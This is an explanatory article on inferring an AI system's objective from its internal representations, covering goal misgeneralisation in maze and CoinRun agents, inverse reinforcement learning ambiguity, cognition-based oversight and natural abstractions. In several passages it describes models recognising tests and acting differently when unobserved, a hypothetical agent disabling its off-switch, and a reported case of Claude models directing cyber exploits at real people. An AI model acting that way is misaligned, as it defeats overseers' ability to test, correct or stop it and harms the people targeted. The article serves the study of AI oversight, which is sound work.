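# Inferring what an AI system is optimising for from its internal concepts

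## What it means to infer an objective from a system's concepts

Inferring an AI system's objective from its concepts means examining the inside of its neural network to work out what the system is optimising for. A network forms internal representations of things relevant to its task, such as an object's position or the identity of whoever will grade its answer. Some of these representations influence its choices, and one of them may represent its goal. This approach is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. It matters to AI safety because training can give a system a goal that no one intended.

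For example, an AI agent, a program that chooses its own moves, controls a mouse in a maze and receives a picture of the maze as input. Its developers trained it to run to a yellow diagonal line, but now they put it in a maze containing only a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. An overseer wants to know, before the mouse moves, which of the two it is after. The training record doesn't settle this, because "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" would both have earned full reward. The overseer can wait and watch, or look inside the network for the object whose position drives the choice of move.

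In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built this maze and found that the mouse went for the gem in 89% of the 102 runs they counted. They excluded mazes where the path to the gem passed through the line. The mouse had learned to follow colour rather than shape, though nothing in its training had favoured either.

### The objective in training and the objective in the system

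The gem-seeking mouse still navigates mazes competently, but it goes to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call the reward that the developers train on the intended objective, $R$, and the reward that the agent appears to optimise the behavioural objective, $R'$. They define goal misgeneralisation as an agent keeping its skills in a new environment but scoring badly because $R'$ differs from $R$. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea from reward-trained agents to any learning system, and adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. The mouse meets this condition because it could walk to the red line.

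A behavioural objective is something an observer infers from conduct. Langosco and colleagues write the inference as

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\tau$ is the record of what the agent did. The probability of a candidate goal $R$ is proportional to how likely an agent pursuing $R$ would be to act that way, times how plausible $R$ was beforehand. Nothing about the network's internals enters the formula.

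An older pair of terms does refer to the internals. Training is a search through possible networks, guided by a criterion that programmers specify. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls this criterion the "base objective". Sometimes the search finds a network that itself searches over possible outputs. The criterion in that inner search is the "mesa-objective", from the Greek for "below". It is whatever training happened to find that performed well, rather than something programmers specified.

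Under that definition, a network that runs no search has no mesa-objective. This is too narrow for the mouse, which may follow learned rules of thumb (yellow patch to the left, so turn left) and still reach the gem nearly every time. It is better to define an objective more broadly, as the criterion by which a system's internal machinery selects actions. That machinery, called action selection, may use search, learned rules or both.

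### Activations, layers and concepts

A neural network turns its input into an output in stages called layers, each of which takes in lists of numbers and computes new lists from them. An activation is the list computed at one layer for one position in the input (in a language model, roughly one word). In a large language model, an activation holds thousands of numbers, none of them labelled.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" recognisable across different contexts. "Cheese location" and "grader" are both concepts by this definition. The survey adds that a concept need not have a natural human description. This is a problem for an overseer who hopes to infer a network's goals in plain English.

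It would be convenient if each concept had its own number in the activation. Often it doesn't. Single neurons, the units that produce these numbers, tend to respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human eye. The usual explanation is superposition: the network stores more concepts than an activation has numbers, so concepts have to share. Researchers therefore often model a concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the whole list. An activation $h$ is then approximately a weighted sum of such patterns,

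$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

with each weight $\alpha_i$ giving the strength of concept $i$ on the current input.

Representing concepts as directions makes them easy to measure and change. In a toy example, the activation is (3, 1, 2) and the direction for "gem on the left" is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the strength of the concept, 1.8 + 0 + 1.6 = 3.4. Adding five times the direction to the activation turns it into (6, 1, 6) and raises the strength to 8.4. If the mouse now turns left where it used to turn right, the concept has some influence on its moves. Deliberately changing an internal state in this way is called an intervention, and adding a direction while the model runs is called steering.

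How far the linear picture holds is an open question. Barez and colleagues count the success of steering along single directions as evidence for it, but they also list concepts that networks encode in curved shapes or spread over several interacting parts of the activation. They treat linearity as an approximation that works in some settings. They warn that a direction that changes behaviour may be only one of several places where the network represents the same concept.

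### An overseer and an agent

A simple model of oversight has two parties, an agent and an overseer. The agent observes its environment through sensors and acts on it, reliably steering it towards some set of outcomes. The overseer, which may be a person, a team or another AI system, also observes the environment and the agent's behaviour. It knows how the agent is built, can inspect the agent's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and activations, and can stop, correct or retrain the agent.

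The overseer has to find out what outcome the agent is steering towards, and compare it with the outcomes the overseer wants, before the agent gets there. The timing doesn't matter with the mouse, but if an agent is working to disable its own off-switch, a correct diagnosis afterwards is of very little use because the overseer has lost the means to act on it. Early behaviour may not reveal the target in time. If the gem and the line both lie down the same corridor, the mouse's first twenty steps look identical whichever one it is heading for. The agent's internals can reveal the target earlier, since the agent must already be using some information about it to choose moves that lead there.

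The model makes one generous assumption, that the overseer has access to the AI system's internals. Barez and colleagues point out that people who deal with a system as a black box often cannot see or alter its activations. For commercial systems, the overseer therefore usually has to be the developer or someone the developer has given access.

### Four links from concept to judgement

Suppose the overseer finds something in the mouse's activations that tracks the gem. Four claims stand between that finding and a decision about whether to let the mouse run:

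1. The concept is present in the system's activations.
2. The system's behaviour depends on it.
3. It serves as the goal, and not as mere knowledge that the system uses along the way.
4. The overseer can judge the goal so described.

The presence of a concept is the easiest thing to show, but it is the weakest evidence of what the system is optimising for. The common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one chosen property from the system's activations. But the mouse's input is a picture of the entire maze, and traces of everything in the picture can persist through many layers. A probe might therefore locate the red line quite well even if the mouse makes no use of that information.

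To show dependence, the overseer has to intervene. Barez and colleagues separate methods that only describe a network from those that establish cause and effect. Probing becomes a causal method when researchers use the direction a probe found to alter the model and see what changes.

A system's behaviour can depend on a concept without that concept being its goal. The mouse's route depends on the walls, and removing its representation of them from its activations would presumably make it navigate badly, but that wouldn't show that the mouse was seeking walls. A mouse that fled from gems would need to track them as closely as one that sought them. A system may also pursue something only as a means, as a burglar pursues a key. Philosophers and AI researchers call such a goal instrumental, and a goal that a system pursues for its own sake terminal.

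The goal "reach the yellow gem" is easy to judge. *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (Marks, 2024) gives a harder case, a model that classifies factual statements as true or false. The model might contain a concept for "true" or one for "true according to smart humans". These concepts agree on every statement that people can check, so an overseer who found one of them would have trouble telling which it was. The difference matters most on questions where humans are wrong.

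### Behavioural and cognition-based oversight

In behavioural oversight, an overseer judges a model by its outputs, perhaps with help from other models. Marks uses the term "cognition-based oversight" for judging a model by whether it produces its outputs through the intended process.

To isolate the difference, he posed a problem in which behaviour cannot help. Two classifiers, $C_1$ and $C_2$, give the same answer, $C_1(x) = C_2(x)$, on every input $x$ that the overseer can draw from some source, so more testing on that source can't tell them apart. Only one of them reaches its answers in the intended way, and the overseer has to say which one without any labelled example on which they disagree.

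Marks and his co-authors studied a version of this problem with a single suspect classifier. They trained a small language model, Pythia-70M, to name a person's profession from text in which profession and gender always went together. When they tested it on balanced data, in which the two varied independently, they found it had learned mostly gender. It was 87% accurate for gender and 62% for profession. They then asked whether someone without the balanced data could have caught the error. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They picked out the 67 features with the most causal influence on the classifier's answers and examined what activated each one. About 55 were related to gender. Switching those off raised accuracy on profession to 89%, and then retraining the final layer raised it to 93%, matching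 a classifier trained on the balanced data from the start.

Looking inside the model succeeded here, but on about the easiest case possible. Anyone can recognise a feature that responds to female pronouns, and Marks calls the interpretation step trivial in this case. He expects the same procedure to fail completely on the truth example, where the good and bad features would look alike. A classifier also has no goal in the sense that the mouse does, so the experiment tests whether researchers can find the concepts behind an answer, not whether they can recognise an objective among them.

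Cognition-based oversight can use methods other than reading activations. Marks now leads a team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that looks for suspicious processes behind a model's behaviour. According to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, the team also works on ways to question models about their reasoning and motives. Cognition-based oversight still needs some evidence from behaviour. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals must rest at least partly on behaviour, for example because malign reasoning found there also predicts what the model does. Similarly, most people would believe a claim about the mouse's goal once it had correctly predicted a few dozen routes. With a dangerous agent, the overseer would need to find harmless predictions to check first.

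### From proposals to audits

Researchers had terms for unintended internal goals by 2019 and demonstrations of misdirected agents by 2021. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers proposed ways to detect such goals from a model's internals and tested them on maze agents and small classifiers. By 2025 developers were using similar tools on their own products. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems with a direct bearing on safety. In a talk soon afterwards, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his thinking had been influenced by Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published the system card for Claude Opus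 4.6, whose alignment assessment included evaluation awareness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool used in that audit, in which one model turns an activation into text and a second reconstructs the activation from the text. The tool revealed cases of evaluation awareness that the model had not mentioned, though the texts also contained details that were plainly false. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved much of its effort to monitoring and to investigating real incidents. He explained that the newest models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that some Claude models had already directed cyber exploits at real people and systems.

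## Why behaviour alone does not settle the objective

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. If overseers could reliably work out an agent's reward function this way, they would have much less need to look inside networks.

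The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 one step away is worth 9 now. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields a higher discounted total reward.

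Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

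Here $R$ is a list of rewards, one per state. $P_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and $P_a$ holds them for an agent that always takes action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the discounted total reward the agent collects from each state by following the policy. The condition therefore means that switching to $a$ for a single step never increases this total. Each inequality rules out some choices of $R$, but usually a great many remain. Setting $R$ to zero in every state always satisfies the condition, because every policy then gives the same total.

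Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy". To resolve it, they preferred rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. They also added a penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states. This produces a single answer, often a sensible one, but the choice comes from the researchers' preference rather than the data.

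Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes a shortest path to a square $x$ in a maze. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps another square, $y$, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the path. In that maze, the two rewards produce the same policy.

### Potential shaping

Some of the surplus rewards come from a simple recipe. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, with zero for states where the run ends, and define

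$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Any policy that is optimal for $R$ is also optimal for $R'$. The technique is known as potential shaping.

Suppose a mouse lives in three rooms in a row: a start room, a corridor and a gem room, where the run ends. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let $R$ be 10 for entering the gem room and 0 for everything else. Let $\Phi$ be 10 for the corridor and 0 for the other rooms. The new reward is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$ for entering the corridor and $10 + 0 - 10 = 0$ for entering the gem room. Each total in the table is the reward for the move plus 0.9 times the best total available from the next room.

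| Move | $R$ | $R'$ | Total under $R$ | Total under $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start room: go forward | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Start room: stay | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Corridor: go forward | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Corridor: go back | 0 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

The mouse should go forward twice under both rewards. But $R'$ gives no reward for the gem, and someone who mistook $R'$ for the mouse's goal would conclude that the mouse was trying to reach corridors. Going forward also beats the alternative by the same margin under both rewards, 0.9 in the start room and 1.9 in the corridor. So even if the mouse sometimes made mistakes, and made them more often when the margin was smaller, they wouldn't show which reward it was optimising for.

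The trick works because the added terms cancel. Along a path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ they are $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, then $\gamma(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1))$, and so on. Each positive term cancels the next negative one, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The mouse can't change where it starts, so every route's total shifts by the same amount. Rearranging the rooms doesn't reveal the difference, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

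That makes potential shaping fairly harmless to an overseer who only wants to predict behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) maps the other ambiguities, including one that can undermine such predictions when the environment changes. Suppose an action drops the mouse through a trapdoor into a left or a right chamber, with equal odds. A reward of 10 for left and 0 for right gives an average of 5, as does 0 and 10, or 5 and 5. The mouse's behaviour depends only on the average, so an overseer can't use it to tell the three rewards apart. If someone rebuilds the trapdoor so that it leads left 90% of the time, the averages become 9, 1 and 5, and the mouse's behaviour may depend heavily on which reward was the right one.

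Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. If the odds of some actions' outcomes change, then for any average values we choose for those actions, some reward gives them those values and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads, which is natural for an agent that cares about outcomes. This ambiguity is harmless if the environment never changes, because all the candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour, but an overseer who tests a system in one setting and releases it into another can't rely on that.

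### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

So far we have assumed that the agent pursues its reward well, or at least errs in predictable ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They were writing about humans, who make systematic mistakes, but the argument applies to any agent whose competence is in doubt. They split a policy $\pi$ into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. They make the generous assumption that the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, but the observer sees neither $R$ nor $p$.

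Consider the mouse that always goes forward to the gem. All of these pairs fit:

- a perfect maximiser of $R$, which rewards reaching the gem;
- a perfect minimiser of $-R$, in other words a mouse that hates gems and reliably does whatever is worst by its own lights;
- a planner that goes forward whatever the reward is, paired with a reward of zero;
- a planner that looks only one move ahead, paired with a reward of 1 for going forward and 0 for anything else.

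Any reward is consistent with the observed behaviour under some planner, since a planner can ignore the reward and output the observed policy. Watching the mouse in more mazes doesn't help, because a minimiser of $-R$ behaves like a maximiser of $R$ in all of them.

Choosing the simplest explanation probably would not pick out a reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The planner that ignores its reward and the one-move planner each take only a line or two of code on top of the policy, so both are close to this minimum. An account that people would find reasonable probably has to contain more information. For a human, it would have to specify, for example, how far irrelevant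 numbers sway what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that a reasonable account must be more complex is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments.

The example of the gem-hating mouse doesn't depend on the conjecture. $(-p, -R)$ differs from $(p, R)$ only by two minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally simple in any sensible programming language.

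Inferring an objective therefore requires more than observation and simplicity. It also requires a premise about what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a "normative assumption". People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what other people want.

Given such assumptions, inference can work very well. Langosco and colleagues ran a small test on a grid where every candidate reward named a single goal square, and they assumed that an agent would noisily maximise its reward. The rival hypothesis was a "device" that follows a fixed rule and has no goal. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it walked competently to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when the policy got lost. The formula already included the planner, in the term for how likely an agent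 with reward $R$ is to take a given path.

The assumption of competence rules out the gem-hating mouse, and it is surely right for a small trained agent, but it is harder to apply to systems with uneven abilities. If a language model fails at a task, it may have been unable to do it or it may not have been trying. These explanations imply very different goals, and the failure alone does not show which is correct.

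### The coin and the right-hand wall

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

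The failure is easy to miss in the scores. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin 59.13% of the time. A policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got the coin 55.50% of the time, because coins often lie in the way. The agent's score therefore does not show even a moderate interest in coins. Armstrong and colleagues then watched individual runs. In one, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

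This is good evidence against "reach the coin", but a third candidate, "go to the wall", also fits. To test it, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "go right". But "go right" is only the best of the candidates considered so far. For example, "get away from the starting point" would predict much the same runs.

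Variety in training changes which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to seek coins anywhere. But in a maze with cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on location. So there's no general rule for how much variety is enough, and a developer has to think of the rival goal to know what to vary.

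### Choosing tests that separate the candidates

The permeable wall suggests a general reply to the pessimistic results, which is to run experiments as well as observe. Amin and Singh made this precise. They set aside differences that no behaviour could reveal, such as whether an agent counts its reward in dollars or cents, and asked how quickly an experimenter could resolve the rest. They assumed that the experimenter can build any environment from a given set of states and that the agent always acts optimally.

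In their method, the experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states. Each experiment tests many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst. In every remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent accepts a gamble with a 30% chance of the worst state, the experimenter makes the next one less attractive, and repeats this process to narrow down the state's value. For 100 states, this takes about 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 more to estimate the values of all the others to within 1% of the range. The number of experiments grows logarithmically with the number of states and the precision.

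Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only add walls to a ten-by-ten maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many wall combinations they tried left an error of more than 5 in the inferred reward for some square. They therefore recommend choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as possible.

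Other researchers have replaced the perfectly optimal agent with a noisy one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, if their dynamics or discount factors differ suitably. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which two environments are enough. These results are encouraging, but they rely on knowing the form of the agent's noise, which is the sort of assumption about the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't supply.

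In CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, ACE, to compare the training levels with unlabelled images from 50 new ones. ACE proposed two possible reward functions, one corresponding to the coin and the other to the right-hand end of the level. A human then chose between two images, and this one bit of feedback was enough to pick out the coin because ACE had already narrowed the options to two. After further training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels.

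In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. They trained a model to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, then tried to recover that reward from pairs of outputs, one from the trained model and one from the original. Their method treats the reward as a weighted sum of features of the text and estimates a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value. When they trained the original model on the recovered reward, its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true one. This is a useful check that the recovered reward works in this setting. They also found that the distribution narrowed over successive batches of data, and they take this as evidence that ambiguity is falling. This is less convincing, because under their statistical model the best fit to each new batch can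 only narrow the distribution, even if none of the candidate rewards is right.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) focuses on pairs of outputs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or with little confidence, and argues that these narrow the set of possible rewards fastest. *IR$^3$* (2026) uses interpretability to look for features associated with gaming the reward, but it looks for them in a reward network reconstructed from the model's behaviour. Any features it finds describe one reward that fits the model's outputs, and a different reward might fit the same outputs.

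All these methods also assume that an agent pursues the same objective in the experiment as everywhere else. A model that can tell a test from real use undermines this assumption. The goals "help the user" and "help the user if this looks like a test, and otherwise do something else" lead to the same behaviour in every situation that the model recognises as a test, so more tests of that sort can't separate them, however well designed. In a Markov decision process, being under test would be part of the state, and the overseer would see only the test states. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal agent's behaviour leaves the reward almost unconstrained in states the agent never visits. Marks's two classifiers present much the same problem, because they agree on every available input.

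Tests that an overseer designs are most informative on systems too simple to recognise that they are being tested, like the CoinRun agent. With more capable models, the overseer can try to make tests look like real use, which helps only while the model doesn't notice. Records of real use avoid this problem, but they are available only after the model has acted.

### What access to the internals changes

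Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is the complete map from its inputs to its outputs. White-box knowledge is the algorithm that produces those outputs. Having it is like having a program's source code and being able to run it step by step, but with all the names replaced by random strings. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels that identify which part holds the beliefs, which holds the preferences, and which selects actions.

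Many different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so even complete knowledge of a system's inputs and outputs doesn't identify its algorithm. An overseer with a network's weights has the algorithm itself, which is a real advance on watching behaviour. But the code has no labels such as "goal" and "belief", and Armstrong argues that anyone who tries to add them again faces the problem of separating the system's goals from its planner.

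Suppose observations feed into two modules, which both feed into a third that selects the action. The wiring doesn't determine which of the two holds beliefs and which holds preferences. Someone could also draw the boundaries differently and count almost the whole network as the action selector, so that the "beliefs" and "preferences" do little more than pass signals along. This is another version of the planner that ignores its reward. Simplicity again favours the wrong answer, because a diagram with fewer meaningful boundaries has a shorter description.

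Labelling parts of a network as beliefs or preferences requires assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like. Armstrong assumes, for example, that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs as new observations come in. In the gem maze, the network's record of the gem's location has to change with every new maze, while whatever sends the mouse towards gems should stay the same. Each assumption of this kind rules out some labellings. It may also be that nothing in the network fits the label "preference", and that the goal is only a summary that observers find useful.

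A system's internals provide evidence that its behaviour can't. Two goals that lead to the same moves may require different information. An agent trying to reach the coin has to locate it, but one trying to go right doesn't. If the coin's position has no influence on the part of the network that picks moves, an overseer can rule out "reach the coin" even on the training levels, where both goals produce identical behaviour. Internals could also help with a model that recognises tests. An overseer who found the model's internal representation of being tested could suppress it and see whether the model acted differently.

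CoinRun also shows that a component's label can mislead even when the designers supplied it. The agent has an actor, which picks moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic is the part of the agent that comes closest to being labelled "goal". Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, which correctly indicated that the agent had not learned to value coins. But in levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An overseer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop there, but it never did.

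## The argument that an objective must show up inside the system

An agent that is trying to reach the coin in CoinRun has to locate it. The target information argument generalises this point. It concludes that an agent that reliably brings about some outcome must contain information about that outcome before it happens, so an overseer could in principle find the information in time to act on it. The argument has three premises:

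1. The agent reliably steers its environment to a particular outcome.
2. To do this, its action selection has to pick actions that lead to the outcome over actions that don't.
3. It can only do so by using some information about the outcome.

The agent acts before the outcome occurs, so the information must be available to it by then.

A thermostat is about the simplest case. Suppose it turns on a heater when the room is below 20°C and an air conditioner when the room is above 20°C. At 22°C it cools the room, but a second thermostat set to 25°C would heat it. Both receive the same reading, so the difference must lie inside them. That difference is a single constant, the target temperature, which an engineer could read from the code before the room reached 20°C.

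Suppose an agent's action is $a = f(o, \theta)$, where $o$ is everything it has observed and $\theta$ is everything that was built or trained into it. If two agents of the same design act differently after the same observations, then $f(o,\theta_1) \neq f(o,\theta_2)$, and so $\theta_1 \neq \theta_2$. This is hard to dispute, setting aside agents that act at random, but it shows only that the agents differ somewhere inside. The difference may not be recognisable as a goal.

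A chess engine works out where various moves lead and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, rather than storing a response to every position. A crude function might count 1 for each pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, then subtract the opponent's total. If one move leads to a score of +5 and another to +1, the engine plays the first. Reversing the function's sign would leave the engine's model of the rules unchanged but make it try to give its pieces away. The information about the engine's target is therefore in the evaluation function. But an overseer who knew nothing about chess could read the function perfectly and still not foresee that the engine tends to checkmate its opponents.

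In training, the CoinRun agent reliably got the coin just by going right, apparently without using the coin's position. The argument's first premise therefore applies only to outcomes that an agent keeps reaching when circumstances change and such shortcuts stop working. An agent that can disable its off-switch in an unfamiliar building probably meets this condition, since it would need to know where the switch is and how people are guarding it.

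### Why the information might take the form of concepts

The thermostat's target never changes, but a mouse looking for cheese needs the cheese's current location, which differs from maze to maze. This kind of information should be easier to find, because an overseer can move the cheese and see which activations change. The mouse also needs some description of cheese to know what to locate, which may be harder to detect because it stays the same in every maze.

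In principle, a network could store a move for every possible picture of a maze, but even a 25-by-25 maze allows far too many arrangements of walls, mouse and cheese to store separately. An efficient agent would reduce the picture to the few things that affect its choice, such as the location of the cheese, and use the same machinery whatever else the picture contained.

This explains why an agent would have concepts, but not why humans would recognise them. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at roughly the same concepts because of the environment's structure. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that distant parts of the world mostly affect one another through a few summary quantities, while noise wipes out the rest. Any mind that needs to predict distant events therefore has reason to track those quantities.

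Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when this kind of agreement is guaranteed. A latent is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. They call a latent $\Lambda$ natural over two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once $\Lambda$ is known, neither observation says anything more about the other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
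- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so the remaining uncertainty, $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ or $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$, is zero.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure it from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas, and once we know it, examining the molecules in one chunk teaches us nothing more about those in the other.

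Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, each using a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent always determines it. Bob's latent must account for everything the two observations have in common, and by redundancy this includes the value of Alice's latent. The converse also holds. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. So if every latent Bob might choose determines Alice's, each observation alone must determine hers, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell show that both results are robust to small errors in the conditions.

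The converse also shows how weak the guarantee can be. If Bob's latent is the exact state of every molecule in one chunk, it determines the temperature, but Bob may have no useful concept of temperature. An overseer inspecting Bob would have to calculate the temperature rather than find it. Natural latents also don't always exist, and temperature is a much easier case than honesty.

### Whether networks learn similar concepts

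Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts largely converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Researchers have found many apparently human concepts in neural networks, and have grafted or merged parts of separate networks. Wentworth and Lorell also cite Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks converge on similar representations as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text.

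One way to test this is to take 1,024 images with captions. For each image, researchers find the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to that image's caption. The score is the share of images in the first list whose captions appear in the second. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

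*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence between networks was an artefact. On several measures, networks with wider layers look more alike by chance. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions to estimate the scores expected by chance, then counted only similarity above that level. With this correction, the correlation between similarity and a language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure of overall layout, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. As models improve, their representations become more alike in which inputs are close together, but not in how far apart the inputs are.

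The agreement is still partial. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) tested newer models and found agreement scores above 0.3 between vision and language models when the captions were clean and informative, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, one vision-language pair reached at most 0.143. On detailed captions, language models that did better on a test of general knowledge were also more similar to a vision model, with a correlation of 0.66. Skill at mathematical word problems showed no significant correlation with this similarity. This is roughly what we would expect under the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the two kinds of model have facts about the world in common.

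Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, report a less encouraging result. They measured how far apart each of 16 language models placed pairs of sentences, and correlated these distances between models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs, but only about 0.10 among each sentence's closest neighbours. This does not necessarily contradict Gröger and colleagues, who asked which kind of similarity grows with capability, not how much models agree overall and among close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues more generally that studies in this area conflict because they use different criteria for similarity.

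The low local figure matters to an overseer because models may agree that honesty is a different topic from football while drawing different distinctions within honesty. The goals that an overseer most needs to tell apart, such as "help the user" and "make the user feel helped", are probably close neighbours. However, agreement held up when Wu and Khosla grouped sentences by meaning instead of by closeness inside a model. The correlation was 0.50 among paraphrases of the same sentence and 0.48 across a varied set.

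Agreement between networks also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared what humans and 21 language models associate with abstract concepts. The best model's associations correlated with humans' at only about 0.38, while the estimated ceiling for agreement between humans was about 0.97. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. They relied more on verbal associations than people did, and less on emotions and other inner states.

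Brain recordings offer some support for shared concepts. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found common structure across languages, although the match was far from perfect and was weaker between less closely related languages. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) found that the layers that best predict brain activity are those where a model builds abstract features, not those that refine its next-word prediction.

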